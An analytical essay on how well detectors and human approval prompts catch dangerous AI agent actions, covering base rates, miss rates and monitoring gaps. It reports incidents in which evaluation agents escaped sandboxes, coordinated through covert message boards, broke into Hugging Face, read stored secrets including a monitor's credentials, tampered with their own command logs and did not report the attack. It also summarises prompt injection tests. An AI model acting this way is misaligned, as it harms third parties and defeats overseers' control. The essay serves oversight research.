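The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. These are the figures for the same check and the same million actions at other base rates:

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
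| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 8 | about 2 | about 4,000 | 0.2% |

The argument comes from older work on detecting break-ins to computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in leaving about ten records. If ten records count as one event, the network has 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. A detector that caught both but raised a false alarm on one event in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and again only 2% of its alerts would be real. For two-thirds of its alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

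Axelsson called the tendency to overlook this the base-rate fallacy. More than two decades later, Erbacher wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the fallacy "remains in effect" because people still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

When dangerous actions are rare, lowering the miss rate barely raises the share of alerts that are real. In the example with 100 dangerous actions, a check that missed nothing would raise that share only from 2.0% to 2.4%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 17%. Misses still matter because the missed actions do the damage, so an operator has to track the two rates separately.

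How much the false alarms matter depends on who handles them. For a pre-action check, 4,000 false alarms may mean little more than 4,000 retries by the agent, which is a small number out of a million actions. If every alert goes to a person instead, that person has to read about 48 false alarms for each true alert.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a poor detector can look excellent. The check in the example classifies 99.6% of actions correctly. A detector that allowed everything would be correct on 99.99%, because only 100 of the million actions are dangerous, but it would catch none of them. Operators should therefore ignore overall accuracy. They should be equally wary of a claim that nearly all the actions a detector allowed were harmless, because that would be true here of almost any detector.

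A count of blocked actions can be misleading too. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and calls this evidence that the check is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block. Nobody can tell how much danger the check prevented without knowing how long the sessions were and how many of the blocks were correct.

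### How misses accumulate

An operator who fears a single disaster needs the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through. The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − m)^n for a miss rate m and n independent attempts, applies equally to an agent's honest mistakes. At Apollo's 7%, ten dangerous attempts give

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52,

or a 52% chance of at least one miss.

| Miss rate | 1 dangerous action | 5 | 10 | 50 |
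|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 7% | 7% | 30% | 52% | 97% |
| 17% | 17% | 61% | 84% | more than 99% |

If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, about 100,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. A single programmer might take a long time to reach that number, but a company with thousands of agents could reach it quickly, so the same detector may be adequate for the programmer and inadequate for the company. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% over 100 dangerous actions, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05%, far lower than any nonzero rate measured in the tests of auto mode.

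Assuming independence can make these figures too high. Suppose a detector has a 7% miss rate because it always misses one kind of action and catches all others. The number of misses in a deployment will then equal the number of times its agents take that kind of action. If the agents always take the same kind of action, but the operator doesn't know which kind, the chance of at least one miss in ten attempts is 7%, the same as for a single attempt. If they take a mixture of actions, the chance is between 7% and the 52% that independence implies.

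Real results can fall well short of the formula's prediction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of five prompt injection tasks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The average success rate on single attempts was 57%. If every task had succeeded at that rate on each independent attempt, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. Repetition raised the average only to 80%, because some tasks kept failing.

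An average doesn't show such differences, so CAISI recommends also reporting results for each task. Its five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

### What a small test can rule out

A measured miss rate is only an estimate, even for the actions it covers. Anthropic's nine misses in 52 real overeager actions give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. In the example of a million actions, the expected number of misses could be anywhere from 9 to 30, not just 17.

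A larger test would narrow the range, but real dangerous actions are scarce. A tester would need about 1,350 of them to estimate a miss rate near 17% to within two percentage points. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a company would have to search about 13.5 million actions to find that many. This is a good reason to use synthetic cases, but a large synthetic test gives a precise miss rate only for cases like the ones its designers invented.

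A measured miss rate of zero also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that 720 attempts all fail is (1 − p)^720. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.4%, so Trajectory Labs' result makes a higher success rate unlikely if its 720 runs were independent.

The runs probably weren't independent, because Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and a model that recognises an attack on the first run is likely to recognise it on the other nine. If the 72 scenarios are the real sample, the same calculation allows an attack success rate of up to about 4%, rather than 0.4%. Over ten independent attempts, a 0.4% rate gives about a 4% chance of at least one success, while a 4% rate gives about a one-in-three chance.

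Several of Ji and colleagues' actions could come from one session, which created a similar problem, so they resampled whole requests 10,000 times rather than individual actions. This gave a range of 73.8% to 87.4% around their 81% result. Even the low end is far above 30%, the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's small March sample. The gap between the two results is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the difference in test cases can explain it.

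A miss rate is also uncertain because a detector can judge the same action differently from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's check three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. With no change in the actions or the user's requests, a single run of this small test could therefore have produced a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

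All these ranges describe cases like those in the test, and a fixed test set does not bound what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

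## What happens when the detector is not running, or nobody acts on the warning?

A miss rate describes how well a detector judges the activity it receives. It leaves out dangerous activity that the detector never receives, alerts that leave no record, and warnings that reach people who then do nothing. A pre-action check that blocks automatically doesn't depend on anyone's response, but a monitor that only raises alerts does. For such a monitor, the share of dangerous actions that lead somebody to step in is

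c × (1 − m) × r × a,

where c is the share of dangerous actions within the monitor's coverage, m is its miss rate on those, r is the share of the resulting alerts that reach a person, and a is the share of those that the person acts on in time.

Suppose a monitor covers 80% of dangerous actions and misses 7% of the ones it covers. If 95% of its alerts reach staff, and staff act on 70% of those, someone intervenes in about 49% of dangerous actions. Halving the miss rate would raise that to only 51%, while acting on 90% of the alerts received would raise it to 64%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which the detector's accuracy hardly mattered because coverage, alert delivery or staff response had failed.

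### Nearly eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But agents had learned to leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and some had reached the internet.

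The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
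| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package server failed under the agents' activity, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the server, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
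| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
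| 20 July | Responders found credentials that matched the Hugging Face break-in | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

On 27 June the detector raised a correct alert, and responders traced the activity to the right evaluation but underestimated how serious it was. Agents had gained administrator control of the package server the day before, and responders did not discover this until 5 July. One likely reason for the misjudgment is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so activity that would alarm a security team elsewhere can look like ordinary work there.

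OpenAI's responders did act in July, removing shared credentials and closing the route the agents had used to gain control. But the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents had been communicating, so they treated the problem as a weakness in a server. The agents were still ready to look for another way out. OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

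The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, which agents were also attacking. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI's detectors had not helped end it. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons outside investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Even on 19 July, responders only began stopping runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. An agent that holds a detector's credentials may be able to interfere with the detector, so a slow response can also weaken later detection.

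Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible for most of the attack. Six days later, they found another version from that family still in use. A person with the authority to stop an agent also needs an accurate list of where it is running.

### Would the missing monitor have raised the alarm?

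OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated the monitors on training runs for its most advanced models and on agents working inside the company, which it considered the highest risks. It had also switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

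That is a good reason to remove a check that blocks attacks, since blocking would change the test's result. It doesn't justify removing a monitor that only reads the trajectory and alerts staff, which wouldn't change the result. OpenAI's monitors covered a "significant majority" of its internal coding agents' activity, but none of the runs where the agents had the fewest restrictions. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would have thought coverage was high and missed this gap.

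OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible because agents regained internet access about three days before the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data, and they often described what they were doing openly in their reasoning. More than 50 agents had joined the main message board within hours of its first message, and the monitor needed to flag only one of them. Even if it missed 90% of such trajectories, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 50, assuming the misses were independent. They would not be, because most of the agents were copies of one model and reasoned in similar ways, but the monitor would still have had many opportunities.

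However, OpenAI made this claim about a monitor it had improved during the investigation, using what it had learned to raise the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The result is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence about how the July version would have done, and weaker still about a different kind of incident. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tried the reviewing agent from Codex on a set of the recorded runs, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That suggests existing detectors could recognise much of the danger when they are run.

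OpenAI did not publish a false alarm rate with its claim, and false alarms are a particular risk in a test where agents attack software on purpose.

Staff also have to make a decision when they are paged. A day's warning would have let them stop the runs with many hours to spare if they had moved as fast as they did on 19 July, but the agents would have carried on if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

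Like any monitor that reads reasoning, this one could also fail if a model conceals its intentions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

### What outside investigators found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not test OpenAI's claim about its monitor. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's response. The scope covered 26 June to 13 July, so it included neither the late-May sighting nor the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

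METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to report because nobody was on the other end of the conversation, but they did not look for a way to reach someone. OpenAI found that some agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds, but METR's search suggests that these agents did not tell a human about their objections either. Operators therefore should not count on agents to report one another, especially where the agents have no channel for doing so.

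The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They found its judgement unreliable, and the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The search could have missed a few attempts to warn somebody, but probably not a common pattern of warnings.

METR also identified at least 96 transcripts in which agents had altered the recorded output of some of their own commands, in what looked like small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true only if those monitors use a different record from the one METR received. Either way, a monitor that reads trajectories is only as dependable as its logs, so the operator has to keep those logs where agents cannot change them.

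### A detector that left no record

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The case involved chats with models, not agents. Contractors talked to Anthropic's models on what the company calls human feedback platforms and rated the answers for use in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the detectors meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not block anything on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even attackers who were less capable.

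The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the detectors flagged. If only the blocking had been off, somebody could have reviewed the flagged conversations within days. With both off, Anthropic could find dangerous conversations only by searching the raw transcripts.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately test the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That is probably right,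 but the model may have missed some misuse in its review, and staff read only transcripts it had flagged.

The same failure could happen with an agent detector, because it wasn't specific to chat. Agent detectors also have settings that exempt certain users or kinds of work, and companies tend to exempt their own internal activity, as OpenAI did with its evaluations. The consequences could be worse with agents, because an agent may have done damage before anyone searches the transcripts, whereas a person who gets dangerous advice from a chat model still has to carry it out.

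A disabled detector is easy to overlook because everyone hopes to see no alerts. Over enough traffic, though, a complete absence of alerts should arouse suspicion. A detector that raised a false alarm on only one harmless exchange in a million would still have raised about 133 over this period. Operators can look for disabled detectors by counting alerts separately for each platform or type of work and investigating wherever the alerts stop. A company-wide total might not reveal the problem, since the detectors were still running elsewhere.

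Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps it does not know about.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider, rather than Anthropic's own systems, alerted the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

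### Wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI has now extended its monitoring to the kind of work it left out before. It requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra models, it requires monitoring of all work with tools. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to slower detectors that need more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Because that cost gives companies a reason to leave some activity unmonitored, a written requirement is more dependable than deciding project by project.

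OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning. The most serious alerts page security, safety and research staff at any hour, and those staff can end the run. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so about an hour can pass between the flag and the pause.

Under this second limit, the pause rule, a run should stop when staff are unsure, unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. Previously, the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. If the alert on 19 July had fallen under the rule and paged staff at once, they would have had to pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

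It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. Staff knew that day that the activity was real but judged that it did not justify stopping the run. If "false" means that the activity did not happen, the rule would have required a pause. If it can also mean that the activity was not serious enough, staff could still have made the same decision. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity, and the pause rule will depend heavily on this list. For example, OpenAI could classify any unauthorised communication between agents as serious, regardless of content.

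The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. If a monitor raised ten false alarms a week and staff could disprove eight of them in time, the other two would stop runs unnecessarily. Staff under pressure to keep work moving may then start dismissing alerts too easily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in how the company screens the tasks it trains models on. Automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

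OpenAI is also specifying who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach began after OpenAI had approved a restart. Whoever approves one should have to ask what the agents did before the shutdown, as well as whether engineers have fixed the server. OpenAI is building tools that end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

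Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside company's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask why the testing partner, Irregular, had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped to design or review the partner's monitoring.

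Even the search for past incidents was incomplete. Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the scan had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

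Over the summer, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. Anthropic also asks them to monitor each run continuously, using a monitor that is given the agent's permissions and restrictions.

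For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a detector that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The stop doesn't depend on how quickly anyone responds, whereas an agent under OpenAI's rule may keep working for up to an hour. But every false alarm also ends a task. That matters little in an evaluation, where the tester can run the task again, but an abrupt stop in a live system can itself do harm, for instance if an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database.

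## Do people who approve each action catch what the detector misses?

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code relied mainly on approval prompts, which show the user each command to allow or refuse. The user may have information that the detector lacks, such as which branches a colleague still needs, so careful users could in principle catch many of the detector's misses. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people do this, along with data on how its customers use the prompts.

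### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and gave them a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

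The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and testers had blocked only six of the 116 that it allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap. It is less clear how well the result carries over to people at work. A tester loses nothing if a command wipes a practice system, and may assume that nothing in a paid study can do real harm. Someone about to approve the same command on their own company's database has more reason to read it. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, which would make the testers look better than real users. Anthropic describes the testers as "paid developers" in a chart caption but gives no measure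 of their experience.

The 13.6% rate could have two explanations. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results are consistent with either explanation. If the second is correct, an operator could look for the careful people and assign the approvals to them.

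The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention fades. But people who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start, which could explain part of the fall. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

Anthropic also didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless commands. Its customers refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, which would mean they weren't clicking entirely at random.

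Anthropic measured its own product and published the results a week before making the product the default. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI security, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic thinks rates this high mean many people click by reflex. That is probably right, but the rate alone doesn't show it. If 1 in 10,000 commands is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.99%.

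Claude Code can also ask the user to approve a whole plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans. Many of those rejections are probably requests for changes, since the menu's refusal option is "No, keep planning", so the 39% isn't a measure of dangers caught. It does suggest that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

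Research from outside Anthropic also suggests that people often approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't measure how many dangerous actions they let through.

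Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully did not review actions much more closely than other developers did. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. A developer who checks every line of the finished code can still miss damage the agent did while working, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

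### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live company database, meant a score of 7 or more out of 10. By the model's grading, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

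These were real users with their own systems at stake, which removes the main doubt about the paid testers. However, the users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises, in which case more harm would be likely under manual approval even if both kinds of review were equally good.

The percentages also describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. At Anthropic's rates, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. An agent that stops less often can also do more in one session, so a fair comparison would count harm per action, which would make auto mode look better than a count per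 session does.

The grading model adds more uncertainty because it had to judge what each user had asked for, the judgement that auto mode's own check most often gets wrong. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader could miss some of the harm that the check allowed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents more harm than manual approval. It is better evidence that manual approval fails to prevent a good deal of harm, because a person was supposed to be approving the actions in these sessions.

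### Average users and careful reviewers

In the same announcement, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the study, which measured people who approved commands as they went along, not people who had set out to examine one important change. To beat the check on commands like those in the study, a reviewer would have to catch more than 89% of them. Anthropic's data can't show how many people could do that if they tried.

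Some of Anthropic's customers already reserve their attention in this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work. When a session touches the company's live infrastructure, he switches to a mode that allows file edits but requires his approval for most other commands, and he verifies each action by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, goes back to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code on his behalf. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Because these accounts come from satisfied customers, they illustrate careful review but don't measure how much it catches.

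High stakes and knowledge of the risks don't reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more problems and approved more actions. Simply telling staff to take care with important systems is therefore unlikely to help much.

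### Why people overlook rare dangers

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

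Trained professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the additions over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible to trained readers, since all six found seven of them in the laboratory and at least one found each of the other eight.

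Although the laboratory and the clinic differed in more than how common cancer was, lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where they believed that the patients were real. But false alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be chance. This pattern suggests that people need stronger evidence to report a target when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers then also look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that nothing is there.

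Reading a shell command differs from searching an X-ray, so these miss rates won't carry over directly. But the conditions are similar, because a user who has seen hundreds of harmless commands has learned that the next one is almost certainly harmless too, and can save time by only glancing at it.

Loss of vigilance, in which attention drifts during long periods of watching, is a separate problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that an inattentive observer could miss entirely, whereas medical images stay on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen until the user answers, so they can't miss it by looking away. But they can answer without thinking, and the testers' decline after 50 prompts is consistent with fading attention.

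The third cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

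| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers, so the experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in practice. Training may not remove it either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the effect.

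An approval prompt puts the user in a similar position. The agent has proposed a command, its earlier commands were nearly all fine, and the user must now find a reason to disagree. A detector can make this worse, because people may assume that a command it doesn't flag is safe. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Users may likewise check a command less carefully if they know a detector has already passed it.

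### Trained readers who work with a detector

A large Swedish trial shows that people with a detector can do better than people without one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

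| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The miss rate fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, with no increase in false alarms. Sánchez notes that the AI system also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancer was rare throughout, so the system helped people in conditions where they usually do badly.

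The benefit to patients is less certain. The drop in cancers that appear between screenings, which include those that radiologists missed, was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the higher sensitivity may come from finding tumours that would never have caused trouble, but the trial didn't measure how often this happened. Elsewhere, the gains in detection vary. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection with AI support rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found only about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

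The main Swedish trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists added. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, while AI with one radiologist found 104% as many. The radiologist therefore seems to have increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, though the margins of error overlap.

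Radiologists in breast screening have advantages over programmers approving commands. Reading mammograms is the radiologists' job, whereas approval prompts interrupt a programmer who is trying to finish something else. The screening system also gives the radiologist a particular spot to examine, which takes little effort to check. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps with such tasks but not always with open-ended ones. In a trial with 50 physicians working through difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A user who has to work out what a long shell command will do faces a similar problem.

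### What improves approval

An operator can remove many harmless requests, which gives people less to read and makes dangerous commands a larger share of what remains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. If a user would otherwise see 1,000 prompts, two of them dangerous, and the sandbox removes only harmless ones, 160 remain and the dangerous share rises from 0.2% to 1.25%. Wolfe's participants still missed 30% of targets at about that level. They missed 16% when targets made up 10% of what they saw, but the user would reach that share only if the number of prompts fell to 20.

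Which requests a system removes matters as much as how many. A "don't ask again" button also cuts prompts, but it approves future commands that nobody has seen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests such choices in a simulation that assumes each prompt makes the next approval more likely. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those percentage points came from actions it no longer asked about. The ranking of policies depended on how quickly the simulated users tired, but even attentive users can't catch an action through a prompt they never receive. Operators should therefore keep the prompts for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. Users seem to want something similar, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive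 code.

Fewer requests also give people less practice. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who checked patients for adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall. If practice does matter, though, people who leave routine commands to auto mode may be less able to judge the rare ones they still review.

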